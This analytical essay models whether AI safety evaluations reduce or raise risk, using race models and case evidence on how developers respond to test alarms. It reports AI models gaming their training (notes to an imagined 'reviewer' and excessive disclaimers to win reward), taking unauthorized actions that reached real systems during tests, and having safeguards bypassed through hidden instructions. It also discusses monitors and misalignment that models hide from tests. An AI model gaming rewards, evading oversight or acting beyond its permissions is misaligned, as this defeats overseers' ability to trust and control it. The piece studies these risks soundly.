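The existing laws cannot settle the dispute, because legislators wrote them when evaluators already existed. None of the three requires a developer to prove a model safe before building it, so they are better evidence that evaluators help to pass moderate laws than that evaluators help or hinder the strict one. A 27.5% chance of a law that averted nine tenths of the harm also seems high, given the money available to its opponents. The political argument is a reason to raise *c*, but probably not enough to make *c* large unless developers are themselves quite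 cautious.

### What outside tests have changed

If the same critic was right that outside evaluations had never constrained a model before its release, *a* would be close to zero for those evaluations.

Government testing had led Anthropic to change its safeguards by October 2025. Zhang (2025), in *Anthropic Enhances AI Security Through Collaboration with US and UK Institutes*, reports that the American and British institutes examined several versions of the filters on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and found that attackers could get past early versions, for example with hidden instructions. Anthropic patched the flaws and restructured the safeguards to prevent similar ones. Anthropic had invited the testers, and this is its own account, so the case does not show that outsiders could force it to make changes.

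In June 2026, three months after the critic wrote, an outside finding led Anthropic to withdraw two new models, Claude Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5. The US government had barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department acted after Amazon and other companies warned that people could get round the models' safeguards. The standoff lasted 18 days. Tom's Hardware reports that it ended when Anthropic added a filter against one technique flagged by Amazon researchers, and the government's testing centre reviewed the safeguards.

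The critic's claim was about tests before release, so this case does not refute it. The formal tests had been reassuring. American and British government testers, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and none of them found a method that would unlock a broad range of hacking abilities.

Such a drastic response also does not necessarily mean a high *a*, which measures the harm averted, not how drastic the action is. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that the demonstration the company reviewed had found only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could find without a bypass. If so, the shutdown averted very little harm. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the modest fix that ended the ban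 is consistent with it. The episode does show that a government will stop a leading model at short notice, which could avert a great deal of harm in a more serious case.

So the critic was right in a narrow sense, because before March 2026 there was no well-documented case of an outside test forcing a company to block or delay a model. That doesn't mean outside tests changed nothing.

### What developers did after their own alarms

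Developers have responded more strongly to their own findings. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public because it could find and exploit software flaws. Only a closed network of partners could use it, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. Gizmodo reports that Anthropic published a document explaining the decision and describing other worrying abilities, including deceptiveness.

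Withholding a model prevents nearly all the harm its public release would have done, but only until a comparable model is available. About two months later, Anthropic released Fable 5, which it had developed to give the public Mythos's abilities with safeguards. Part of the benefit may last longer, because partners could use that time to fix flaws that attackers would otherwise have found. The value of *a* here depends on how many flaws they fixed and how well the later safeguards held, and nobody has published an estimate of either.

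The same company reacted quickly to some smaller warnings during training. In February 2026, staff noticed that Mythos Preview was learning to fool its training process. The model wrote notes in its code to a "reviewer" whom no one had mentioned, and added excessive disclaimers to win a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a version that predated the behaviour, and changed the tasks that had taught it. In April, the company froze all changes to its training tasks for about a month. It flagged problems in more than 10% of the tasks and reinstated those tasks only after fixing them.

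OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in summer 2026. OpenAI's pause lasted two weeks and followed the breach of Hugging Face. Anthropic stopped its higher-risk training on unreleased models for several weeks after its models got into real computer systems during outside tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Both companies acted after a test had turned into a real intrusion, so the pauses are weaker evidence of what they would do after an alarming result in a test that stayed contained.

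A pause does little to reduce risk if the company then carries on as before. Anthropic used the time to build a system that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test and alerts a person. OpenAI introduced monitoring that automatically pauses a model if staff cannot resolve an alert within 30 minutes (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). An automatic pause depends less on managers' willingness to act. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed predictable, verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions. He added that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

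One reaction may have temporarily weakened detection. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports that Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models for several weeks. Stopping the tests made sense because they had caused the incidents, but the suspended tests could not reveal other dangers.

Developers sometimes pause without an alarm. Anthropic disclosed in its filing that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by more than a month to protect its models and intellectual property from theft. In November 2026 Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment, and wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that no incident had prompted it. Precautions taken without an alarm are better evidence for *c* than for *a*.

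Anthropic had moved in the opposite direction in February, when it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. In November, the Center for AI Safety cited that decision in a statement calling the company unsafe. The decision was a change in general policy, not a reaction to one model's test results. But a company is easier to hold to account if it has promised in advance to stop after certain results, so the change is a reason to expect a somewhat lower *a* in a future race.

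### Alarms that changed little

Anthropic traced its models' behaviour in the July 2026 incidents partly to two failings. The models may have explained away evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had described both failings in documents it published with earlier models, but it did not act on them enough. It still let outside partners run models with reduced safeguards in test environments that mostly relied on a single layer of defence, and it generally checked only a sample of the records afterwards.

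Anthropic found that human reviewers had also dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, which left those tasks in use too long. By spring 2026 the company was producing new tasks faster than it could vet them. A developer that wants to respond to every alarm may still fail if it gets more than its staff can investigate.

Other warnings had no visible effect on a release. In November 2024, testers in the first joint evaluation by the American and British governments got an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet to give answers that its safeguards should have blocked. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* mentions no change to the model as a result. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had cooperated with simulated requests to plan terrorist attacks and design bioweapons. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with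 OpenAI for security tests* mentions no restriction that followed. Both companies stressed that the tests were artificial, so inaction may have been reasonable, and either company may have made fixes without announcing them.

The British institute's findings on Mythos 5 are harder to dismiss. It recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Anthropic tightened its containment and monitoring, but a few weeks later it released Mythos 5.1 without a pre-release test by the same institute. Nothing published shows that the findings were the reason for the missing test. But if developers can choose their testers, an evaluator that raises alarms may lose access to later models, which would lower *d* for those models.

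Ignored alarms may also weaken later ones. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, written when OpenAI's o1 was recent, Leicht argues that publishing worrying results and then releasing the model anyway teaches people not to react. If the results show serious danger, evaluators should call for the release to stop. If they only show where the technology is heading, dramatic coverage gives opponents a reason to discount a real emergency. Leicht suggests that somebody, not necessarily the evaluators, should attach a clear recommendation to each set of results, ranging from no limits to no release, so that others could later check whether a warning had been wrong.

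Events since then only partly support Leicht's worry. Companies and governments did more about alarms in 2026 than in 2024, so years of inaction had not stopped them from responding. But the models were also more capable, and several of the responses came after real intrusions. The habit he describes could still have delayed or weakened those responses.

### Defensible values of *c* and *a*

Values from about 0.05 to 0.6 seem defensible for counterfactual caution (*c*). The low end describes a developer that is in a close race, faces no legal limits, and takes a few routine precautions that do little against severe harm. The high end requires a cautious developer, a fair chance of a strict law, or both. If a developer's own precautions would avert 30% of the harm and a strict law 90%, *c* reaches 0.6 only if the law has an even chance of passing.

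The average across all developers is probably in the lower half of this range, because most of the evidence of caution without alarms comes from Anthropic, and other companies may also build dangerous systems. If cautious developers, with a *c* of 0.5, account for 30% of the expected harm and the rest have a *c* of 0.1, the average weighted by expected harm is 0.22.

The response to an alarm, *a*, is the chance that people act multiplied by the share of the remaining harm that their action averts. If they act on 80% of alarms and avert half of the remaining harm each time, *a* is 0.4. If they act on 30% and avert 30%, it is 0.09. Most of the values that the cases suggest fall between about 0.1 and 0.7. Values near the top require a company to withhold a model or fix the problem properly, as Anthropic tried to do when its training went wrong in February. Values near the bottom fit a patch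 against one technique when many others remain, or a published warning that nobody follows up.

Estimates of *a* from the public record could be too high, because companies announce their pauses and have less reason to publicise the alarms they ignored. The estimates could also be too low, because routine fixes before release rarely make the news. The response to an alarm may be weaker for hidden misalignment than for misuse, because retraining a model could teach it to hide a bad tendency instead of removing it.

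High values of *c* and *a* also tend to occur together, because the same willingness to hold back produces both. If both equal *w*, the break-even detection power is *k* / (1 − *w* + *k*), which rises with *w*. If people give up half their caution after a pass (*k* = 0.5), testing must catch more than 36% of dangerous systems to reduce risk when *w* is 0.1, and more than 56% when *w* is 0.6. In practice, an alarm gives people a reason to act that they lacked before, so *a* is probably higher than *c* at most companies. With *a* at 0.4, *c* at 0.2 and the same *k*, the break-even point is about 24%.

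## Why a well-informed developer may also take more risk

A developer that knows exactly how weak its tests are may still take more risk after a pass, because it wants things besides safety. The well-known argument that accurate tests will leave the developer better off doesn't show that they will make a catastrophe less likely.

### Free information helps the person who uses it

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers a rational person's expected utility, which is the average value that person places on the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea back to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a Polish philosopher, and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

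The proof compares choosing now with choosing after a test. Someone who chooses now must pick one action to cover every possible result. Someone who waits can pick the best action for each result, and can always stick with the original choice. If *V*(*j*, *k*) is the expected value of action *j* when the result is *k*, multiplied by the probability of that result, then

**Σₖ maxⱼ *V*(*j*, *k*) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ *V*(*j*, *k*)**

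The value of testing first is at least as high as the value of choosing now. The two are equal only if the same action is best whatever the test finds.

Suppose again that a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and that a test catches half of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. The company earns 10 units by releasing a harmless model, loses 100 by releasing a dangerous one, and earns nothing by holding the model back. Without the test, releasing the model is worth 9 − 10 = −1 units on average, so the company holds it back. With the test, there is an 85.5% chance that the model is harmless and passes, and a 5% chance that it is dangerous and passes. A policy of releasing only after a pass is worth 8.55 − 5 = 3.55 units on average, so the company now releases the model if it passes and still holds it back after an alarm.

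The company is 3.55 units better off, as Good's theorem implies. But its chance of releasing a dangerous model has risen from zero to 5%, even though nobody overrated the test. If a dangerous release had meant a loss of only 50 units, the company would have released the model even without the test, and the same test would have cut that chance from 10% to 5%.

The company may also ignore harm to other people, as in the earlier example of the identity checks. If a dangerous release did 400 units of harm to the public on top of the company's own loss of 100, the test would add 20 units of expected public harm for a private gain of 3.55. Even a developer that bore all the harm itself could accept more danger because it thought the benefits were worth it.

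#### What the theorem assumes

In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms states the assumptions behind the proof. The test must not change the thing it measures. Skyrms illustrates a violation with a man in a comedy film who has to keep a match dry and lights it to check. The same actions must be available before and after the test, and the decision-maker must expect to revise beliefs correctly and then choose the best action.

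AI tests can break the first of these assumptions, as when OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a safety test. Trusting a test too much causes a different problem, because the theorem uses the decision-maker's own probabilities, even if they are wrong. Suppose a company would lose 200 units by releasing a dangerous model and believes the test catches 95% of dangerous models. It expects to gain 7.55 units by releasing after a pass. But if the test actually catches only half, the company loses 1.45 units on average, whereas it would have lost nothing by holding the model back.

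Information can also leave people worse off when others respond to the fact that someone has acquired it. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) lists this 1971 result by the economist Jack Hirshleifer among the known exceptions to Good's theorem. AI companies have rivals who watch them closely, so this exception could apply to them.

### When safety work lowers the chance of survival

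The economist's model of restraint mentioned above shows how far lower risk and higher expected utility can diverge. In the model, one developer chooses how capable to make an AI system, which either causes an existential catastrophe or is safe. The chance of survival is exp(−*C*/*S*), where *C* is the system's capability and *S* is the amount of safety work that other people have already done. This chance falls with capability and rises with safety work.

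If there is no catastrophe, the developer's payoff is *C* + *v*, where *v* is the value of life without AI. A catastrophe is worth zero. The developer therefore chooses *C* to maximise

**expected payoff = exp(−*C*/*S*) × (*C* + *v*)**

A small increase in capability raises the payoff from surviving by a proportion 1/(*C* + *v*) per unit and lowers the chance of survival by a proportion 1/*S*. The developer keeps adding capability until the two are equal, which happens at *C* = *S* − *v*. Putting this into the survival formula gives

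**chance of survival = exp(−(1 − *v*/*S*))**

If *S* is no greater than *v*, the developer builds nothing and survival is certain. With *v* at 1, the results are:

| Safety work (*S*) | Chosen capability (*C*) | Chance of survival | Developer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1.21 |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 1.89 |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 4.07 |

Doubling safety work from 2 to 4 would raise the chance of survival from 61% to 78% if the developer left capability at 1. Instead the developer triples capability, and the chance of survival falls to 47%, but the developer's expected payoff rises by more than half.

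The result depends on how good life would be without AI. If it would be as bad as a catastrophe (*v* = 0), the chance of survival is 37% regardless of the amount of safety work. If it would be worse, safety work raises the chance of survival. The economist thinks a positive *v* is more typical, and gives aeroplanes as an example of safety leading to more accidents. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now.

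#### When the result fails

Flying also shows why safety work does not keep backfiring. Once planes were safe enough for people to use them widely, further improvements greatly reduced the chance of a crash on each flight. Airlines had little to gain by flying more recklessly, so added risk-taking offset little of the improvement.

The same thing happens in the model if capability has an upper limit. If *C* cannot exceed 3 and *v* is 1, the developer reaches the limit when *S* is 4, and the chance of survival is 47%. Doubling safety work again, to 8, raises that chance to 69%, because the developer cannot respond by building anything more capable.

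Developers may also take time to respond. Until they do, the world gets the full benefit of the safety work, and the chance of survival in the example is 78%. The delay matters more if the most dangerous period is short.

Safety work is also less likely to backfire if it mainly protects weaker systems. Suppose it halves the hazard of any system with a capability of up to 1 but does nothing for stronger ones. A developer that starts at *S* = 2 then has no reason to go beyond 1, and the chance of survival rises to 78%. Work that makes the strongest systems safer encourages developers to build them. The economist expects compensation to be only partial in most cases, as researchers have usually found when they measured it.

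### Why evaluations differ from safety work

In this model, safety work changes the technology, while an evaluation changes only the developer's beliefs about it. Suppose *S* is 2 but the developer believes it is 4. The developer chooses a capability of 3 and expects a 47% chance of survival, but the true chance is 22%. Its true expected payoff is 0.89, less than the 1.00 it would have got by building nothing.

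An evaluation that corrected this mistake would raise the chance of survival from 22% to 61% and the developer's payoff from 0.89 to 1.21. The economist therefore lists evaluations as one alternative to safety work, as a way to inform decision-makers that a system is riskier than they think. He adds that such efforts could also backfire somewhat, for different reasons.

One of those reasons is that developers can also be too pessimistic. If *S* is 2 but the developer believes it is 1, the developer builds nothing. An accurate evaluation would persuade it to choose a capability of 1, and the chance of survival would fall from 100% to 61%. The formula for the net effect leaves out this loss, because it treats every system as either dangerous or harmless and includes a loss only when a test misses a danger. When danger is a matter of degree, even a perfect test can lead a developer to take more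 risk. So whether accurate evaluations help depends partly on whether developers start out too confident or too cautious.

Exaggerated claims about progress are also harmful. Suppose a developer correctly believes that *S* is 2, and then safety work doubles it to 4. The chance of survival falls from 61% to 47% if the developer knows the new value, but to 17% if it thinks *S* has risen to 8. A developer that always believes *S* is twice its true value always takes too much risk, but more safety work still changes its chance of survival in the same direction as it would for an accurate developer. The economist suggests favouring safety work whose benefits people underestimate.

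One commenter on the model objected that people who build AI and people who work on its safety often want much the same things and disagree mainly about the risk. The economist replied that values matter too, since some people care mostly about the next few decades and others about the distant future. Evaluations could settle much of the disagreement if the commenter is right, but if values matter more, a developer could accept every result and still take risks that others would reject.

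Another commenter thought that much safety research, including evaluations, helps by giving developers a shared understanding of the risk. Without it, the most optimistic developer may go ahead while the rest hold back. Suppose *S* is 2, but one developer believes it is 1 and another believes it is 4. The first builds nothing, and the second builds a system that leaves a 22% chance of survival. If both learn the true value, each builds a system with a 61% chance of survival, which makes the overall chance 37% if the two risks are independent. The first developer takes more risk than before, but the second takes so much less that the overall risk falls.

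### How information changes a race

With competition, the effect of a test result also depends on what rivals do about it.

#### Learning about the risk

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government making them. Each firm can develop at any speed from zero to a maximum of one. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* below that maximum. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms ignore harm to other people.

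A firm's profits grow at rate *α* as its own capability increases and shrink at rate *β* as its rival's does. The outcome depends on the hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes while capability is ahead of safety:

- If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), two firms level with safety cannot sustain a pace that matches it, because each would gain by racing ahead.
- If the hazard is between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, the firms may either keep pace with safety or race, depending on what each expects the other to do.
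- If the hazard is higher still, permanent racing is no longer stable, because a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know the hazard, but their results suggest how news about it could change the firms' behavior. In one of their examples, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is one half, so the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Suppose the firms believe that the hazard is a constant 0.9 and keep pace with safety, which involves no risk of disaster. Then an accurate evaluation shows that the hazard is only 0.4. Both firms switch from pacing to racing, so a disaster is certain eventually. With the example's discount rate of 3, each firm's expected payoff rises by only about 4%. An evaluation that raised their estimate from 0.4 to 0.9 would make pacing possible again but would not guarantee it.

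#### Learning about rivals

Firms may also find out late what their rivals are doing, because rivals use new models internally before releasing them. A firm that speeds up in secret can then build a lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh find that, in the middle range of hazard, pacing can last only if this delay is short enough. With the numbers above, the longest delay that allows pacing is about 0.61 units of time at a constant hazard of 0.9, and about 0.09 at a constant hazard of 0.6. So firms that think the risk is fairly low need to see each other's progress much sooner for pacing to last.

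Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an evaluator such as METR, working inside the companies, could track their unreleased models and shorten the delay. It could do this even if its tests were bad at detecting danger, as long as they measured how capable the models were. The formula for the net effect leaves out this benefit. But racing remains a stable outcome however short the delay, so firms that already expect each other to race may keep racing.

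*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists, examines transparency and trust between firms that cannot restart development once they stop. If firms get only very unclear information about each other, one may learn too late that the other has stopped, so both may race until disaster strikes. When each firm has little trust that the other is rational, every equilibrium ends that way. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Evaluators could help firms see what their rivals are doing, but it is less clear that they could make firms trust each other's judgement.

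Seeing a rival's strength can also make a race more dangerous. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, modelled two states competing to build a powerful military technology. Each state starts with some research capability and decides how much of it to give up for safety. The rest is its performance in the race. A "decisiveness" value sets how much a lead in performance affects the chance of winning. A lead of 0.2 gives a state a 55% chance if decisiveness is 1 and an 88% chance if it is 10.

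When rival states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart but cut back on safety to win if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is larger unless the race is highly decisive, so it is usually safer for capabilities to be public than for each state to know only its own. They cite Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

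Hostility between rivals may change this. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that if states are moderately hostile, the one that is behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in an earlier version of that work, a wider gap between very hostile states increased the risk. Neither model is about evaluations, but published test scores show how close AI developers are. The models suggest that such scores are more likely to be harmful when a small lead decides the race or the rivals are very hostile.

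#### Audits and safety gains

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, applies a race model to the audits in the White House accord. A catastrophe at any AI company would destroy the value of them all, but each company keeps the benefits of going faster and counts only part of the danger it adds. It accepts another month of delay only if that month reduces the total hazard by at least

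***Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π***

Here *N* is the number of companies, *r* the monthly discount rate, *κ* the advantage of arriving a month earlier, and *π* the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. With three companies and Gan's other values, the threshold is 8.3% a month. If a rule set one speed for every company to maximise their joint payoff, a reduction of only 0.25% would justify a month of delay.

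Gan starts by assuming that the companies race through the most dangerous stage of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The 75% comes from another group's worked example. If safety research became 25% more productive and the companies did not speed up, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63%. In the model they do speed up, so it falls only to 66%. Across the cases Gan tried with more productive safety research, faster racing cancelled 26–34% of the gain.

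The accord requires audits but does not limit speed. If the audits led every company to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 54%. If the companies also followed a common rule on speed, it would be about 4%. Gan does not model how well audits detect danger, so these figures are not evidence about detection power.

They are more informative about the response to an alarm. If an alarm persuaded one of the three companies to slow to the pace of the common rule, the other two would slow down only partly, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%. If all three slowed to that pace, the chance would fall to 6%. An evaluation that leads one developer to act may therefore reduce risk much less than one that leads all of them to act.

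Compensation is only partial in Gan's model, but in the economist's model it can make things worse. Modeling Cooperation, a research group that built an interactive version of another race model, gives one reason results can differ. When companies are holding back for safety, a safety breakthrough lets them push for more performance, and competition can cancel the breakthrough's benefits completely. When companies are already close to the limit of what they can build, they have little room to speed up, so safety research reduces risk. In that model, a breakthrough can increase total risk only under restrictive assumptions, which the group considers highly unlikely to hold in practice. This is a reason to treat the fall from 61% to 47% as possible rather than typical.

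#### What people did in a race experiment

The models assume that firms weigh risks accurately and respond to them. Participants in an experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, did so less than expected. They played in pairs and chose between safe and unsafe development each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied the race, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

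The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the risk was higher, but they found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. They were substantially more likely to choose unsafe development after their rival had done so, and falling behind also seemed to encourage unsafe choices, though that evidence was weaker. The researchers looked for these two patterns only after their original predictions had failed.

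Unlike companies, the players risked only their own winnings, and they had less time and expertise to study the risk. But if companies respond to competition in a similar way, learning that a rival has slowed down may make them more careful than an accurate estimate of the danger would.

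## The range of the net effect when its inputs are uncertain

The evidence supports only a range for each of the four quantities. Putting a best guess for each into the formula gives a single net effect but doesn't show how much it could vary. Using the full ranges shows whether evaluation reduces risk under every reasonable set of values or only under some.

### How a range differs from an average

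The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes an urn of 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The chance of drawing red is exactly one third, but the chance of drawing blue could be anything from zero to two thirds.

Suppose a bet pays 2 units if its colour comes up and loses 1 unit if it does not. A bet on red is worth exactly zero on average, and a bet on blue is worth anything from −1 to +1, depending on the chance of blue. If every chance of blue in the range is equally likely, the blue bet also averages zero, so comparing averages hides the fact that its value is uncertain while the red bet is known to be fair.

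A credal set contains every probability assignment that a person regards as reasonable. For the urn, it contains one assignment for each possible number of blue marbles. The encyclopedia compares it to a committee whose members each hold one precise opinion. Some members think the blue bet gains and others think it loses, so the sign of its value is undetermined. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) similarly suggests reporting AI risks as ranges, such as a 25% to 50% chance that a model gives inaccurate information instead of a 40% chance.

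Averaging opinions can also create beliefs that nobody held. Suppose one expert thinks that each of two tests misses a third of dangerous systems, another thinks that each misses two thirds, and both think the misses are independent. The first expert puts the chance that both tests miss a dangerous system at one ninth and the second puts it at four ninths, which averages to about 28%. But their average estimate of each test's miss rate is one half, so if the misses were independent, both tests would miss only 25% of dangerous systems. The averaged opinion therefore implies that the tests tend to miss the same systems, which both experts deny.

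Even precise inputs can give a range of results when nobody knows how they are related. If two tests each catch 60% of dangerous systems and their overlap is unknown, together they catch between 60% and 100%. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, treats failures as independent only when there is evidence that they are, such as separate code, data and suppliers.

### The highest and lowest values

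The net effect rises with detection power (*d*) and the response to an alarm (*a*), and falls with relaxation (*k*) and counterfactual caution (*c*). It is therefore lowest when *d* and *a* are at their minimums and *k* and *c* are at their maximums, and highest when these are reversed. These two cases give the exact bounds if each quantity can take any value in its range regardless of the others.

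Take wide ranges: *d* and *a* from 0.2 to 0.8, *k* from 0.1 to 0.8, and *c* from 0.1 to 0.7. As shares of *pH*, the bounds are:

- lowest: 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.3 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7 = **−0.436**
- highest: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = **+0.574**

Given the uncertainty in the inputs, evaluation could either increase or reduce expected harm. At the lower corner, it more than doubles expected harm, from 0.30*pH* to about 0.74*pH*. At the upper corner, it reduces expected harm by almost two thirds.

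Taking an average does not resolve this, because the result depends on how detection is expressed. If all values within each range are equally likely and the quantities are independent, the average net effect is +0.06*pH*. Someone equally ignorant about detection might instead treat all values of the number of dangerous systems caught for each one missed as equally likely, which raises the average to +0.12*pH*. If they treat all values of the number missed for each one caught as equally likely, the average is just below zero. Both ratios run from 0.25 to 4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example from climate science. A person who treats all fall rates of ice in clouds as equally likely cannot also treat all residence times as equally likely, although the two describe essentially the same thing.

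The ranges that the evidence supports are not much narrower: 0.1 to 0.7 for *a*, 0.1 to 0.8 for *k* and 0.05 to 0.6 for *c*. With the earlier ranges for *d*, they give these results:

| Type of danger | Range for *d* | Net effect, as a share of *pH* |
|---|---|---|
| Ability that adds modestly to misuse | 0.3–0.7 | −0.32 to +0.46 |
| Ability that adds greatly to misuse | 0.6–0.9 | −0.17 to +0.60 |
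| Misalignment that the system does not hide | 0.3–0.95 | −0.32 to +0.63 |
| Misalignment that the system hides | 0–0.6 | −0.48 to +0.40 |

For every type of danger, evaluations could either raise or lower risk on balance. If the other three inputs took their worst values, a test would have to catch more than 92% of dangerous systems to reduce risk.

### Whether the corners describe anyone

The lower corner describes an odd developer. By default, its precautions would avert 60% of the harm, yet after an alarm it averts only a tenth of the remaining harm, and after a pass it drops four fifths of its precautions. The developer in the upper corner is also odd, though less so. It takes almost no precautions by default but averts 70% of the harm once it has a reason to act.

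The same company often shows both kinds of caution. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, recounts how Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered a critic of the company's record with a list of costly steps, including strict biology filters and the delay of Mythos. The biology safeguards began without an alarm, while the delay followed one. However, one company cannot establish a pattern across the industry, and the critic had his own list, which included Anthropic's heavy spending on speeding up AI research.

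Strong responses may also be rare. According to thezvi's *Claude Mythos*, Mythos was the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2 that its developer initially withheld from the public entirely. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 as a general precaution, without knowing what the model might do, and not in response to an alarm, so of the two cases only Mythos is evidence of a high *a*.

The lower corner is more realistic when the caution and the response come from different groups. If evaluations prevented a strict law, the legislature would have become less cautious, while companies that never wanted the law would still decide how to respond to alarms. That could combine a high *c* with a low *a*. The corner is therefore unlikely for a single developer, but people who expect evaluations to displace regulation can't dismiss it.

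### Conditions that settle the sign

Evaluation never adds risk if *d* is at least 0.5, *a* is at least *k*, and *c* is at most 0.5. The test then catches at least as many dangerous systems as it misses. Each catch also reduces harm by at least as much as each miss increases it, because people respond to alarms at least as strongly as they relax after passes, and ordinary precautions avert at most half the harm.

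These conditions are stricter than necessary. When *c* is 0.22, the illustrative average across developers given earlier, a test that catches half of dangerous systems reduces risk as long as *a* is more than about 28% of *k*. For example, if a developer gives up 80% of its caution after a pass, the test reduces risk as long as the developer averts more than about 23% of the remaining harm after an alarm.

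Another route to a definite sign assumes that cautious actors respond more to alarms and relax less after passes. Suppose that *a* is at least *c* and *k* is at most 1 − *c*. A developer with a *c* of 0.6, for example, would avert at least 60% of the remaining harm after an alarm and give up at most 40% of its caution after a pass. Replacing *a* with *c* and *k* with 1 − *c* in the formula gives the least favourable case:

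**net effect ≥ *pH* (2*d* − 1) *c* (1 − *c*)**

Detection above one half is then enough, whatever the value of *c*.

With this assumption, the lower bound in the wide case rises from −0.436*pH* to −0.15*pH*, and the upper bound does not change. With the ranges from the evidence, the whole range of the net effect becomes positive for abilities that add greatly to misuse, from +0.02*pH* to +0.60*pH*. The lower bound is still −0.10*pH* for modest misuse and for misalignment that a system does not hide, and −0.25*pH* for hidden misalignment.

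The assumption has some support, because *a* probably exceeds *c* at most companies, and vaccinated people were less willing than others to relax after a negative Covid test. But the assumption fails for a company that applies full safeguards only until a model passes, which makes *c* high and *k* close to one. If *c* and *a* are both 0.6 and *k* is 1, a test must catch more than 71% of dangerous systems to reduce risk.

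#### Where detection exceeds one half

The share of dangerous systems a test catches depends heavily on how often they misbehave. AdvBench, a public benchmark, has 520 prompts. If any harmful answer counts as an alarm and the prompts act as independent trials, a test of that size catches at least half of dangerous systems when they misbehave on one prompt in 750 or more, but about 5% when they misbehave on one in 10,000.

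Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should shift the odds between a worrying rate of harm and a rate half as high. If the worrying rate is 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts divides the odds of that rate by about 14. If it is 0.1%, the same result only reduces the odds to 77% of their previous value. For harms rarer than about 1 in 72,000, even 100,000 clean trials would not halve the odds. Kaur checked eight sets of evaluations against this standard and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

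This applies to tests that only sample a model's answers. A skilled procedure can provide much stronger evidence if it usually elicits harm from dangerous models but rarely from safe ones. In Kaur's example, the procedure elicits harm from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. One failed attempt is then as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%.

A procedure that elicits harm from 90% of both dangerous and harmless systems doesn't distinguish between them. The conditions above don't account for this, because *d* counts only alarms about dangerous systems. A device that raised alarms at random for 60% of systems would have a *d* of 0.6 and, according to the formula, would reduce risk, although in practice people would soon ignore its alarms. The auditors in the sandbagging exercise had a similar problem in the first round, when they flagged every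 harmless model. A detection rate above one half is therefore reassuring only if harmless systems set off far fewer alarms.

### When a pass never relaxes precautions

One-sided use, in which a pass never removes a precaution, makes *k* zero, so the formula loses its negative term:

**net effect = *pH* · *d·a*·(1 − *c*)**

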